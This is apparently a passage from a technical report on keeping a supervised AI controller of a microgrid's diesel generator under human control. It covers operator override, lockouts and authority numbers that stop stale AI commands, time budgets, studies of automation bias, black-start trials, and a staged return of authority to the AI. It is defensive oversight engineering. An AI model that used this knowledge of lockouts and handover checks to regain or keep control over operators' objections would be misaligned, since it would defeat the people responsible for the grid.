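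| Confirmation | The screen shows that the diesel is supplying power | The screen turns green as soon as the command leaves the desk |
| Lockout | The AI stays out of control until a person lets it back | The AI restarts and regains control |

The desk should keep the operator logged in for the whole shift, because twenty seconds spent typing a password could matter in an emergency. The microgrid also needs a start button that is wired directly to the diesel generator and works without a login or a network. A locked door can protect the button in place of a login.

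Engineers should set the priority between operator and AI commands in the diesel controller, because it is the last device to receive both. A priority set in the screen's software would not affect AI commands that reach the diesel over another link.

Delayed commands are harder to handle. Suppose the AI sends the diesel a stop command at 12:00:00 and a busy gateway holds it for 4 seconds. The operator starts the diesel at 12:00:02, and the stop command arrives at 12:00:04. A rule that discards commands more than 5 seconds old would allow it. Putting an authority number on every AI command is more reliable. If the current number is 41, the override raises it to 42 in the diesel controller, which then rejects any AI command carrying 41. The AI receives the new number only when a person returns control to it.

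Many SCADA protocols, including DNP3, offer a two-step command called "select before operate". The desk selects a device, then sends the command only after the device repeats the selection back. This catches a command sent to the wrong device, but not an engine that has failed to start. The screen should therefore show "sent", "accepted" and "supplying power" separately, with the last taken from a power meter on the generator's cable. If no power appears within 35 seconds, an alarm should prompt the operator to try something else.

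The lockout has to survive a restart of the diesel controller, and it should apply to the baseline controller as well as the AI. The baseline controller stops the diesel when the charge reading is above 80%. If the reading has frozen at 85% while the true charge is 20%, and the baseline controller takes over after the override, it will stop the diesel that the operator started. The baseline controller should control the diesel only after the operator has selected that controller.

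### Commands that equipment should refuse

Protection still has priority over the operator. If someone closes the diesel's breaker before the generator is in step with the microgrid's voltage, the shock can wreck the machine. A relay that compares the two voltages should keep the breaker open until they match, whoever gave the command to close it. Protection should also shut down an engine that is running too fast, and an interlock should stop anyone from energising a line that a repair crew has earthed.

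These refusals depend on local measurements or switches, and they prevent irreversible damage. A guard that relies on the same data as the AI should not be able to refuse a command outright. For example, a guard against overcharging might reject the diesel start because the battery appears to be 95% full. If that reading is frozen, the guard is blocking the one command that would help. It should show the operator the reading that triggered it, then accept the command if the operator presses again.

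Starts and stops also need different treatment, because an unnecessary stop can do far more harm than an unnecessary start. One press should start the diesel, but a stop from the desk should need confirmation whenever the battery could not carry the load alone. The emergency stop beside the engine should work at once, because someone may need it in a fire.

### Testing the command path

| Test | What testers do | Passing result |
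| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost link | Cut the link to the diesel controller just before the operator presses start, then in another run just after | The screen reports an unconfirmed command within 2 seconds, the wired button works, and no old command takes effect when the link returns |
| Simultaneous commands | Send the operator's start and the AI's stop within a hundredth of a second of each other, in both orders, hundreds of times | The diesel runs every time |
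| Two operators | Have one operator start the diesel while another, at a second desk, tries to return control to the AI | The second desk shows who has control, and the AI stays locked out until that person releases it or the second operator formally takes over |
| Mistaken override | Have an operator override an AI that is right, including once by stopping a diesel that the microgrid needs | The screen warns before the stop, and the operator can restart the diesel before customers lose power |

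If the link fails after the command arrives but before the confirmation returns, the operator cannot tell whether the diesel is starting and will probably press again. Repeating a "start" command is harmless, but a single button that alternates between start and stop would shut the engine down on the second press.

Testers should repeat the simultaneous commands with the desk's clock a few seconds slow. If the controller ranks commands by time stamp, the AI's stop may then appear newer than the operator's start and take priority.

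### Two time budgets

How long an operator has depends mostly on when the fault comes to light. Take the frozen charge reading again, with the diesel off and only 15 minutes of supply left above the battery's reserve. If a check flags the reading 5 minutes later, and the diesel needs half a minute to start, the operator has

15 − 5 − 0.5 = 9.5 minutes

in which to act. That has to cover noticing the alarm, comparing the reading with other evidence, deciding, and sending the command. The operator should also leave time for a second attempt, since a failed start would use up about a minute. The last 10% of the battery's charge would supply another 15 minutes, but using it for a slow decision would leave nothing for a diesel that refuses to start.

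The energy count described earlier would have raised the alarm early enough to give the operator 55 minutes. Faster detection therefore gains far more time here than a quicker operator could. Both figures assume steady sun. The one-minute cloud, however, would push the battery to its power limit in 22.5 seconds.

An operator cannot act in time if the solar inverter trips and its 0.8 MW disappears at once. The battery cannot carry the full load alone, so the microgrid is immediately 0.5 MW short. Even an operator who reacted instantly would have to wait 30 seconds for the diesel generator. Only automatic load shedding can help, with relays that disconnect at least 0.5 MW of customer load as soon as the frequency falls. If each feeder carries 0.3 MW, the relays must disconnect two of them.

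An operator can still help before a trip by running the diesel at 0.5 MW or more, which lets the battery cover a complete loss of solar output. This would be sensible if the inverter started giving warnings. Tests in which the inverter trips without warning should be used to assess the relays, without counting the operator's reactions.

### Ironies of automation

Even with plenty of time to respond, an operator must be paying attention and know what to do. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation" that make this less likely. Designers automate the tasks they understand best and leave operators the ones they could not automate. Operators then get less practice at controlling the plant but must take over when conditions are unusual. The rest of the time they monitor a machine that rarely fails, which people do badly.

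Marot and colleagues apply this argument to grid control. Operators who take over from automation need to be more skilled than before and have less other work, so the paper recommends regular training and manual problem-solving. It also describes how experts, whose quick intuition usually works in familiar conditions, may overlook an unusual detail that calls for slower thought. Novices have to think harder about everything and may miss new information while doing so.

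A takeover can fail in four ways, and each has a different remedy.

| Failure | In the example microgrid | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not noticing | The operator never looks at the battery display | Time from the fault until the operator opens the display |
| Wrongly accepting the AI | The operator looks, sees 50%, and agrees to leave the diesel off | Share of bad commands the operator examines and allows |
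| Wrongly rejecting the AI | The operator starts the diesel although the AI's forecast is right | Share of good commands the operator overrides |
| Lost manual skill | The operator decides to start the diesel but gets the sequence wrong | Time and errors in manual operation, compared with operators who work without the AI |

Wrong acceptance is often a result of automation bias, the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence against it.

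Suppose testers show an operator 100 AI commands, ten of them bad. The operator overrides six of the bad commands and nine of the good ones. According to the log, the operator never opened the relevant display for three of the four remaining bad commands, and looked at the fourth but agreed with the AI. That makes three failures to notice, one wrong acceptance and nine wrong rejections, which an overall override rate of 15% would not distinguish. A better alarm might help with the failures to notice, but the wrong acceptance calls for independent data on the display.

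Bad commands should be much rarer in service than in testing. If one command in 10,000 is bad, an operator who wrongly rejects only 0.1% of the good ones will make about ten mistaken overrides for every bad command. Most of a careful operator's overrides could therefore be mistakes, which is tolerable only if a mistaken override does little harm and is easy to reverse.

### Laboratory tasks and nuclear simulators

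The best-known evidence for the ironies of automation is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better in routine conditions and had less work to do, but when the automation failed, they performed worse and understood less of what was happening. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The losses were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

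A supervised AI that sends set-points is well past that boundary. But few of the 18 experiments involved professional operators doing complex work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction with expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. They found no trade-off.

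Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues disputed this conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). A trade-off can appear only if more automation improves routine work. If more automation made no difference to routine work in that simulator, the experiment could not test for the trade-off. In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot deduce from experiments on simpler tasks how people will perform in complex systems.

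In the example microgrid, one operator watches one generator, which is closer to a laboratory task than to running a nuclear plant, so the meta-analysis's warning probably applies. It applies less to a large control room, where several people check one another's work. In either case, the dispute is a good reason to test the site's own operators.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that displays explaining what the automation is doing helped when it controlled individual components. Their third experiment did not reproduce the benefit for automation that carried out procedures itself. This kind of automation is more like a supervised AI, so testers should measure whether an explanatory display leads to faster or better overrides.

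### Trials with grid operators

Grid operators have mostly tested AI that gives advice. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the more detailed trials, though it had only one participant. He worked in a realistic control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, with a simulated grid of 118 nodes. Over three sessions he dealt with seven problems, such as a lost line or transformer, once with a neural network's recommendations and once without. He could try a solution on a study console before applying it on a second console that represented the live grid.

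The AI did not make the participant faster. Excluding one problem he solved from memory, his first attempts averaged 467 seconds without the AI and 544 seconds with it (the paper gives no unit, but seconds fit the task). Statistical tests found no significant effect, which is unsurprising with one person. He finished within the microgrid operator's 9.5 minutes (570 seconds) on five of seven first attempts without the AI and three of seven with it. His problems were harder than starting one diesel, but he knew that each session would bring a fault.

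In five of the seven cases, the operator trusted the AI less than his written procedures, by about one point on a five-point scale. His distrust was reasonable because the AI identified locations by node number, while operators know substations by name. It also often recommended disconnecting customers, though he solved every problem without doing so.

Yet he also rated the AI poorly when it helped. After the loss of one transformer, its advice cut a penalty score for his changes to the grid from 369 to 182. He spent 918 seconds on that problem with the AI, much of it checking the recommendation, compared with 468 seconds without it. His manual allowed 15 minutes (900 seconds) for the most serious voltage problems. A correct recommendation can therefore be presented in a form that takes too long to check.

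In another mistake, which had little to do with trust, the operator found a complete solution on the study console but left out a step on the "live" one because he was confident that a single action would be enough. Some equipment stayed outside its limits. Testers should compare the action an operator planned with the one that reached the equipment, because an operator can make a correct decision and still carry it out incorrectly.

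TenneT's trial of GridOptions had more participants and an easier task. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested all eight senior operators who used GridOptions, one at a time in the real control room. The tool looks as far as 24 hours ahead, so operators have time to think, and it shows evidence for and against each plan.

| Measure | Operators | Score out of 100 |
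| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on 11 set steps | 8 | 90 |
| Trust | 8 | 69 |
| Usability | 3 | 92 |
| Workload | 3 | 0 |

All eight operators completed the steps, four without difficulty. Three operators then used the tool freely, and Viebahn and colleagues chose two of these because they had done especially well. A workload score of zero means the tool is easy to use on a calm day, but also that the tasks were too light to show how operators would cope under pressure. The AI never offered a poor solution, so the trial could not measure whether operators would wrongly accept one. The operators also made too few errors for the researchers to study how they recovered.

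In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight TenneT operators during two half-shifts in a regional control room. They routinely checked forecasts against live data and simulations, partly because they were responsible for the result. That habit should help them notice when an AI is using bad data. But under the pressure of an overloaded line, their attention narrowed, and some watched little except a bar chart of line loadings. After one overload that the forecast had missed, the senior operator applied a quick fix that temporarily left the grid more vulnerable before searching several separate systems for the cause.

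An operator busy with another problem would probably pay little attention to an alarm about a doubtful battery reading. Testers should therefore freeze the reading both during a quiet hour and while the operator is busy. In nuclear simulators, researchers have given operators a button to press when they lose track of the automation, then compared the presses with logs, video and interviews. The same method would help testers distinguish an operator who missed an alarm from one who saw it but was too busy to respond.

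Larger trials may follow. AI4REALNET, the European project behind some of the work on GridOptions, had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios by September 2025, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. They include protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload, and programs that simulate equipment failures and cyberattacks. Those programs could create the bad conditions missing from the TenneT trial, but the project's summary includes no results from operators. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes plans to release the project's assistant, AINETUS, through the open-source foundation LF Energy, which should help other laboratories run such tests.

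None of these trials required an operator to stop a command that an AI had already sent. They give some evidence about distrust and slow checking, and almost none about missed faults or lost skill. Research in other fields doesn't settle which problem to expect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, cites a 2025 review that found too little reliance on AI more common than too much. That finding agrees with the Pacific Northwest trial. But reliance tends to grow with good experience, and a grid operator might watch an AI make correct decisions for years before its first serious error.

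### A manual fallback needs people and practice

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that human oversight is a safeguard only if people staff the manual process, can still do the work without the AI, and practise often enough to keep that ability. If a company has closed down the manual process or let it decay, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional", regardless of what the company has documented. In one example, a firm keeps a call centre as backup for an AI assistant but gradually cuts the staff until they could no longer handle the calls. The paper discusses banks and other financial firms and reports no experiments.

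The argument applies well to the microgrid because the time budgets make it easy to check. Suppose nobody is at the desk at night and an on-call engineer needs 20 minutes to reach it. The slow check leaves the operator 9.5 minutes, so the engineer would arrive too late. The energy count leaves 55 minutes, which gives the engineer enough time to arrive and intervene. A safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough) should therefore state the hours when an operator is present and the longest time the operator needs to respond.

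Many small power plants run unattended quite safely because protection and simple automatic controls handle the faults, so their safety does not necessarily count against Shelby. If the microgrid's baseline controller can manage a frozen reading without help, the control desk can be left unstaffed, provided the safety case does not rely on an operator to intervene.

Practice is easier to neglect than staffing because missed practice doesn't show on a rota. If the microgrid has two real takeovers a year and six operators share the shifts, each will handle one about every three years. A monthly drill would give each operator 12 practice takeovers a year. Some drills should be unannounced and require the operator to run the diesel by hand for an hour, since pressing the override button is the easiest part of the job. The assistant can also help preserve skill. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based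 Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* includes a form of support that requires the operator to reflect or contribute instead of simply receiving an answer.

Drills need people who may be hard to spare. Koster could not get active operators to evaluate his new control-room design because their schedules were full because of staff shortages. A company with similar shortages will find it hard to run integrated tests, and it should ask whether its operators would be free to take over from an AI.

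### A right to override for residents

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes that city authorities and residents' representatives, as well as operators, should be able to pause AI that controls power, buildings or traffic.

| Who may act | Reason | Longest pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety | 4 hours |
| Municipal controller | A measure of fairness, access or service crosses an agreed threshold | 72 hours |
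| Civic board with community members | Serious, lasting or systemic harm | 30 days |

Any resident could ask for an override, but whoever orders one may choose only a fallback that engineers have already validated. A civic board could therefore never send its own set-point, which makes the proposal much safer than it may sound.

In a simulated day-long power shortage, a controller that minimised costs cut 49.7 MWh from customers with medical or accessibility needs and 26.8 MWh from everyone else. Relative to demand, the first group lost 5.6 times as much. Under the proposed override rules, the first group lost 14.2 MWh and the others 62.3 MWh, which lowered the ratio to 0.69. The total was 76.5 MWh in both cases, so the override moved the outages without reducing them. All the data were synthetic, and software applied the override rules whenever a threshold was crossed. The result therefore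 supports a fairer shedding rule but does not show how well people would use the power to intervene.

Mushkani also offers a proof that the fallback limits unfairness over any period if it does so at each moment. The proof is wrong unless the two groups' demands rise and fall together. Suppose that in the first hour the protected group needs 4 MWh and the others need 2 MWh, and the fallback cuts both by half. In the second hour they need 2 and 8 MWh, and nobody loses power. Both groups lose the same percentage in each hour, but over the two hours the protected group loses 2 of 6 MWh, or 33%, while the others lose 1 of 10 MWh, or 10%. The ratio is 3.3, well above the proposed limit of 1.2. A fallback that has to be fair over a whole day must keep running totals for each group.

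For the example microgrid, a municipal pause would come far too late to help with a frozen reading. It could still be useful for load shedding, since engineers decide in advance which customers to disconnect when the microgrid is 0.5 MW short. If the same street lost power every time, a civic board could reasonably order a change. The board would also be another party with power over the AI, so the test with two operators should include a case where an operator tries to lift the board's hold.

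The published algorithm starts a timer when it applies the fallback, but it checks the thresholds again at every step and ends the override as soon as none is crossed, regardless of the timer. In the power simulation, where each step lasts 15 minutes, the fallback could correct the unfairness in one step and the AI could bring it back in the next, so control could alternate between them all day. A lockout that lasts until a person releases it would prevent this.

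## Restoring power and returning control to the AI

Recovery sequencing is the order in which power, data, conventional controls and AI authority return after a disturbance. Before anyone releases a lockout, two recoveries must be far enough along. One restores power to equipment and customers, and the other restores the AI's authority. The two can interfere with each other. If the AI regains control of the example microgrid's diesel generator while the operator is still reconnecting customers, it may stop the generator just before the next group is reconnected.

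### Starting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a total blackout, operators therefore begin with the few plants that can start unaided, such as hydro stations, diesel generators and some batteries. This is called a black start. Each plant energises nearby lines, helps other power stations to start, and reconnects some customers so that the generators have a steady load. This forms an island, a small grid running on its own, which operators later join to others.

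After the Iberian blackout of 2025, Spain had eight black-start islands running by 15:30, three hours after the collapse, according to Power Peak Digest. Some first black-start attempts failed, and some lines tripped repeatedly. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00, more than 15 hours after it collapsed.

Before operators can join two islands, the voltage and frequency on both sides of the connecting breaker have to match closely. The two voltage waves also have to be at nearly the same point in their cycle. If both sides have voltage V but one wave is ahead by an angle δ, the voltage across the open breaker is

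2V sin(δ/2)

If the two sides of an open breaker have the same voltage V, the voltage across the breaker is about 17% of V when their phase angles differ by 10 degrees, and twice V when they differ by 180 degrees. The angle drifts whenever the frequencies differ. With a difference of 0.06 Hz it moves by 0.06 × 360 = 21.6 degrees a second, so the waves line up about every 17 seconds. A synchrocheck relay lets the breaker close only when the differences in voltage, frequency and phase angle are all small.

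Customers also draw more power than usual when their supply is restored. Thermostats normally switch heaters, refrigerators and air conditioners on and off at different times, so only some run at once. After a long outage, nearly all of them start together. Engineers call this surge cold load pickup, and it can last from several minutes to hours.

Suppose the microgrid's customers briefly draw twice their normal load when power returns. Reconnecting them all at once would take 4.0 MW, the combined capacity of the diesel (2.5 MW) and the battery (1.5 MW), so the operator should reconnect one feeder at a time. A feeder that normally carries 0.3 MW would draw 0.6 MW, so the battery alone could pick up two feeders but not three. An AI that forecast the load from ordinary days would predict that the battery could pick up five.

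### Distributed ReStart

Britain's traditional plan for restoring power is to start large power stations, energise the transmission grid and work down to customers. The Distributed ReStart project tested the reverse, starting with small plants on local networks. According to *Distributed ReStart*, a summary by the national system operator NESO, the project ran from January 2019 to October 2023 on a budget of £11.7 million. Its partners were National Grid ESO (now NESO), the network company SP Energy Networks and the consultancy TNEI.

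The early live trials showed that a small plant can energise much larger equipment. NESO reports that the 13 MVA Kendoon hydro generator energised the grid up to 275 kV in April 2022, and that a biomass plant reached 400 kV that June. A third trial, at Redhouse in Scotland in June 2023, started from an 11.6 MVA battery. According to NESO's *Demonstration of Black Start from DERs (Live Trials Report) Part 3* (2023), the battery, diesel generator, solar farm, lines and transformers were all real, but a load bank (a set of large resistors) took the place of customers.

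Transformers caused most of the problems. A transformer can draw a large burst of current when switched on, which pulls the voltage down. A point-on-wave relay reduces the burst by closing the breaker at a chosen moment in the voltage cycle. When the diesel energised a 90 MVA transformer on its own, voltage on the 33 kV network fell to between 23 and 29 kV without the relay, but only to between 30.5 and 31.8 kV with it. When the battery energised the same transformer and a 10.6 km line, all three attempts with the relay succeeded, but two of the three without it tripped. The battery's protection also tripped during one attempt to energise a smaller transformer with the relay.

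In the most instructive failure, the battery and diesel tried to energise the large transformer and the line together without the relay. Voltage fell to 23.6 kV and did not recover. Frequency then fell below 47 Hz, and protection disconnected the equipment. Fifty-two seconds later, the battery came out of standby and re-energised part of the network by itself. NESO concluded that it should not have done so, because staff needed to be sure of the network's condition first. An AI that resumes control as soon as its software restarts would create the same hazard.

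### The restoration controller

GE Digital's *DRZC Independent System Testing* (2023) describes a prototype controller that GE built for these islands. It uses fixed thresholds and calculations, not machine learning. An operator starts each sequence for reconnecting load, and the controller then keeps supply and demand in balance, updating every 20 milliseconds. If frequency changes suddenly, "fast balancing" adjusts a battery or load bank at once. "Slow balancing" then adjusts other plants so that the battery and load bank have room to respond to the next disturbance.

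GE Digital's *DRZC Factory Acceptance Testing 1* (2022) reports a successful first round of hardware-in-the-loop tests. The tests connected the real controller to simulated plants and a simulated network modelled on the Chapelcross area in Scotland. The 25 tests ranged from recognising a dead network to ending island operation, and some tripped several loads and generators in succession. In one example from National Grid ESO's slides on the project, the simulated island picked up 20 MW of cold load. Frequency fell to 48.6 Hz and took about 10 seconds to recover, even though the controller had adjusted its plants beforehand to make room for the load.

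The National HVDC Centre, a separate laboratory, then delayed the controller's messages and found a fault that the first round had missed. A delay of 11 milliseconds or more on the link carrying commands to the plants cut off communication, so the controller could not act. GE has since fixed this. Delays under 50 milliseconds on the link carrying measurements made little difference, and delays of 60 to 80 milliseconds made control worse. At 90 milliseconds or more, the controller rejected the measurements and stopped acting. Rejecting late data is sensible, but it leaves only the generators' own governors to hold an island's frequency.

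At Redhouse, the prototype controlled the real battery and load bank. When testers tripped the diesel at 1 MW, the load bank dropped its 0.6 MW load within 0.86 seconds. In another test, two of the controller's functions worked against each other. The battery reached its upper charge limit, so slow balancing raised the load to stop it charging. That pulled frequency down to 49.7 Hz, where fast balancing cut the load again, and the cycle repeated. Both functions stayed within their limits, and testing either one alone would not have shown the cycle.

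Reconnection to the main grid went smoothly. Staff in SP Energy Networks' control room started the matching process at 11:19, received a "ready" signal at 11:20 and armed the synchrocheck relay, and the breaker closed at 11:21. At closing, the frequencies on its two sides differed by 0.06 Hz and the phase angle between them was 7.5 degrees, which put about 13% of normal voltage across the breaker. In a second reconnection, the battery did the matching and the breaker closed at 8.5 degrees.

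These tests covered lost plants and late messages, but not false readings. When the project ended, NESO's *Closedown Report* (2023) expected restoration services from small plants to begin around 2025. Under NESO's *Distribution Restoration Zone Control System (DRZCS) Standard* (2024), the controller should normally run in a supervisory mode, checking its data and communication links without controlling anything, and become active only during a restoration. It should block any automatic reconnection of load too large for the island, although an operator can override the block.

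### Restoration without SCADA

A blackout can also cut off the grid's data. In 2017 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC studied how operators would restart a grid if SCADA had failed too. The study came after hackers cut power in Ukraine in December 2015 and after a joint review by FERC (2016) covered restoration plans more generally. FERC and its partners visited eight volunteer organisations and examined their plans. They considered failures ranging from a few lost substation links to a complete loss of SCADA.

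All eight organisations said they could still carry out their restoration plans, but more slowly and with many more people.

| What operators lose | What they would use instead |
| --- | --- |
| Remote switching | Field staff who take instructions by telephone, radio or satellite phone |
| Voltage readings | Field staff who read meters and relays, with a spreadsheet in the control room |
| Frequency readings | Reports from the generators that control each island's frequency |
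| The live network display | Paper diagrams, coloured pens and pins |
| State estimator and contingency analysis | Earlier studies, and offline models that engineers update by hand |

The last substitute becomes inadequate as the restored grid grows. Operators can energise the first few lines without a state estimator, but they need one to join large islands. One organisation was planning a manual model that its staff could update every few hours. Some said they might keep islands separate until SCADA returned, especially if a cyberattack had caused the failure and nobody knew whether the attacker was still in the system.

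Backup power was a weakness. Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, but every organisation thought a full restoration could take more than a day even with SCADA working. Some had permanent generators at the substations they would need first, while others relied on batteries or portable generators. Readings available at the start of a restoration could therefore be lost partway through. One organisation pointed out that fuel trucks may be stuck behind electric garage doors or unable to fill up because the pumps have no power.

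The study recommended reliable backup voice communications, enough field and support staff, longer-lasting power at important substations, analysis tools that work without SCADA, and restoration training with SCADA switched off. The training recommendation matters most for judging the study's main finding, because most participants had never included a loss of SCADA in their restoration exercises. FERC and NERC had chosen organisations they regarded as competent, many with experience of storms or blackouts, but the participants' confidence rested largely on plans, so it is weak evidence about how the average utility would perform.

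Some requirements have tightened since. A revised NERC restoration standard took effect in 2019 and added training on returning the balancing of supply and demand to the organisation that normally does it, but its list of training topics still does not mention restoration without SCADA. In Britain, NESO's standard calls for 72 hours of independent power for the communications equipment that a restoration controller depends on. Digital Substation reports that the experts who investigated the Iberian blackout want mandatory black-start tests every three years and after significant changes to voltage regulators or protection. A major update to an AI that controls generators would also be a good reason to repeat the test.

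An AI that normally reads SCADA every 5 seconds cannot run a grid on readings that arrive by telephone. It might still advise the operator, who should check each plan because the worst plans in the FLARE benchmark were very costly.

### An order for returning control

The table gives a possible sequence for the example microgrid after a blackout. The times are illustrative, and those for a real site should come from its own tests.

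| Step | Entry condition | Wait | Abort if | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable supply | All feeders are back, the surge is over and frequency is within 0.2 Hz of normal | 10 minutes | Frequency leaves that band or a generator trips | Operator |
| Trusted measurements | Every reading agrees with an independent one | 15 minutes, including a deliberate change in diesel output | Readings disagree or fail to follow the change | Operator, after a technician's check |
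| Working baseline | The baseline controller holds the diesel at 1.6 MW | 30 minutes | The operator has to correct it | Operator |
| Refreshed AI state | The AI has dropped its old plan and loaded current readings, limits and set-points | 5 minutes | The AI's values differ from the plant's | Control engineer |
| Shadow mode | The AI's values match the plant's | 1 hour | A proposed command would break a limit | Control engineer |
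| Limited authority | The shadow log is clean, and the AI may vary the diesel only between 1.0 and 1.6 MW | 2 hours | An override, data alarm or rejected command | Operator and control engineer |
| Full authority | The log from limited authority is clean | Closer monitoring for a day | Any normal fallback trigger | Operator and site manager |

An abort puts the baseline controller in charge, or the operator if that controller has failed. The sequence then goes back to the earliest step whose condition no longer holds. For example, if the charge reading freezes during shadow mode, the technician must recheck the measurements before the AI can continue.

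The deliberate change in diesel output is meant to expose frozen readings. GE Digital recommends a similar check for plants that join a restoration controller: make a small adjustment, confirm that the plant follows it, and exclude the plant if it does not. The microgrid's operator could run this check at the start of limited authority by having the AI lower the diesel generator's output by 0.1 MW and watching its power meter.

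Software may reduce the AI's authority at any time, but only people should raise it. BC-Simplex's reverse switching condition returns control to the AI automatically, without checking whether the AI's data are correct. Whoever approves an increase should also check that the automation is running, because in 2003 MISO's analyst fixed the state estimator but left its trigger off.

The waits before full authority total four hours, and a delay has its own risks. With the diesel at 1.6 MW in steady sun, the battery charges at 0.4 MW, so a half-full battery would be full in 3 hours and 45 minutes. Limited authority begins after two hours, which leaves time to lower the diesel's output. If no engineer is available to approve limited authority, the operator has to lower the output by hand. After a brief AI crash with no loss of power, the first three steps can be quick checks, and the AI could be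 back in limited authority in just over an hour.

### Why a controller can jump at handover

A controller on standby may still be calculating. Consider a conventional control loop that sets the diesel's output so that the battery charges at a target rate. An AI might choose the target and leave the loop to find the set-point:

u = Ke + I, with dI/dt = ke

Here u is the set-point, e is the target charging rate minus the actual rate, K and k are constants, and I is a running total of past errors. In normal operation, I grows until the error disappears. On standby, the loop's output does not reach the diesel, so the error stays and I keeps growing.

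Suppose the target for battery charging is 0.5 MW, while the fallback holds the diesel at 1.6 MW and the battery charges at 0.4 MW. The error is 0.1 MW. With an integral gain k of 0.01 per second, the integral term I rises by 0.001 MW every second, or 0.9 MW in 15 minutes. If the loop's output was 1.6 MW at the start, its first command after handover would be 2.5 MW. The diesel would go straight to full output, and the battery would have to absorb 1.3 MW.

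Tracking prevents this by pulling the standby loop's output towards the set-point actually in use, uₐ:

dI/dt = ke + (uₐ − u)/T

T determines how quickly the loop follows. Once I stops changing, the difference u − uₐ equals keT. With T at 10 seconds, the difference is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.01 MW, so the handover causes almost no jump, which engineers call bumpless transfer. When the loop takes control, the tracking term drops out and the loop works normally again.

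An AI can hold other old information, such as a forecast, a schedule, its last command or notes in a language model's memory. Before the AI resumes control, its software should replace the last command with the diesel's actual set-point, delete the old schedule and make a new one from current readings. Restarting the program may not be enough, because it may reload the old schedule from a file.

Old settings can also remain in the equipment. At Redhouse, the restoration controller started the battery with a manual reactive power set-point of 500 kVAr. NESO's testers later tried to send a different value through the same controller, but this failed because the manual value was still in force. The new commands worked once the testers had removed it. The refreshed-state step should therefore compare the AI's settings with those in the diesel controller and the battery inverter, and with the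 AI's own records.

### A ramp limit and a second fault

Tracking makes the AI's first command match the current set-point, but the AI may send a bad command 5 seconds later. Suppose it resumes control with a pre-blackout plan to stop the diesel. Without a ramp limit, diesel output would drop from 1.6 MW to zero almost at once, and the battery would go from charging at 0.4 MW to supplying 1.2 MW. A limit of 0.1 MW every 5 seconds spreads the change over 16 steps, or 80 seconds.

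| Time | Diesel output | Battery | Battery power needed if the solar inverter trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.6 MW | Charges at 0.4 MW | 0.4 MW |
| 20 seconds | 1.2 MW | Neither charges nor supplies | 0.8 MW |
| 40 seconds | 0.8 MW | Supplies 0.4 MW | 1.2 MW |
| 55 seconds | 0.5 MW | Supplies 0.7 MW | 1.5 MW, its limit |
| 60 seconds | 0.4 MW | Supplies 0.8 MW | 1.6 MW, 0.1 MW too much |
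| 80 seconds | Off | Supplies 1.2 MW | 2.0 MW, 0.5 MW too much |

The operator or a guard can interrupt the change at any point. Until the 80 seconds are up, the engine is still running and can take more load within seconds, whereas a stopped engine needs 30 seconds to start. But after 55 seconds the microgrid can no longer survive the loss of its solar power. The slow ramp gives people time to react but doesn't make the final state safer. The limited-authority range would make it safer by halting the same ramp after 30 seconds, at 1.0 MW.

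The diesel controller should enforce the ramp limit only on the AI's commands. If the operator or baseline controller has to raise output in an emergency, taking 40 seconds to climb from 0.8 to 1.6 MW could cause a second blackout.

Testers should remove the lower limit of 1.0 MW so that the ramp can run its full length, and add a second fault partway through the change.

| Second fault | When | Passing result |
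| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator presses override | 40 seconds | The diesel returns to 1.6 MW without the AI's ramp limit, and later AI commands have no effect |
| AI's link fails | 40 seconds | The baseline controller takes over within 10 seconds and raises the diesel |
| Charge reading freezes | 40 seconds | The data check withdraws the AI's authority before the battery reaches its reserve |
| Solar inverter trips | 40 seconds | The battery supplies 1.2 MW and no customer loses power |
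| Solar inverter trips | 70 seconds | Relays disconnect at least 0.3 MW of load, and the AI loses its authority |

The last case combines the two recoveries. At 70 seconds the diesel is supplying 0.2 MW, so the battery would need to supply 1.8 MW, which is 0.3 MW more than it can. Once the relays have disconnected a feeder, the operator has to raise the diesel's output and then reconnect the customers, who may draw more than before. If the AI still had control, it would keep lowering the diesel's output throughout, following its old plan. Testers should therefore leave the AI running and sending its stop commands while the operator reconnects the feeder, and confirm that the diesel controller rejects every command.

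## Choosing test cases and judging results

Data faults, weather, authority levels and operators' actions combine in far more ways than anyone can test. A team that picks cases by intuition tends to test the failures it already has in mind, so engineers use systematic methods to choose tests and decide what the results prove.

### From an unsafe command to a test

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts with the losses people want to avoid and works back to the commands that could cause them. Older methods mostly look for parts that might break, but STPA also covers unsafe interactions between parts that are all working correctly, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains.

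Analysts name the losses and hazards, then draw each controller with the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. They ask how each command could be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists four ways, which the table applies to running the diesel generator.

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Missing when needed | The AI keeps the diesel off while the battery is nearly empty |
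| Given in the wrong circumstances | The AI runs the diesel at full output while the battery is full |
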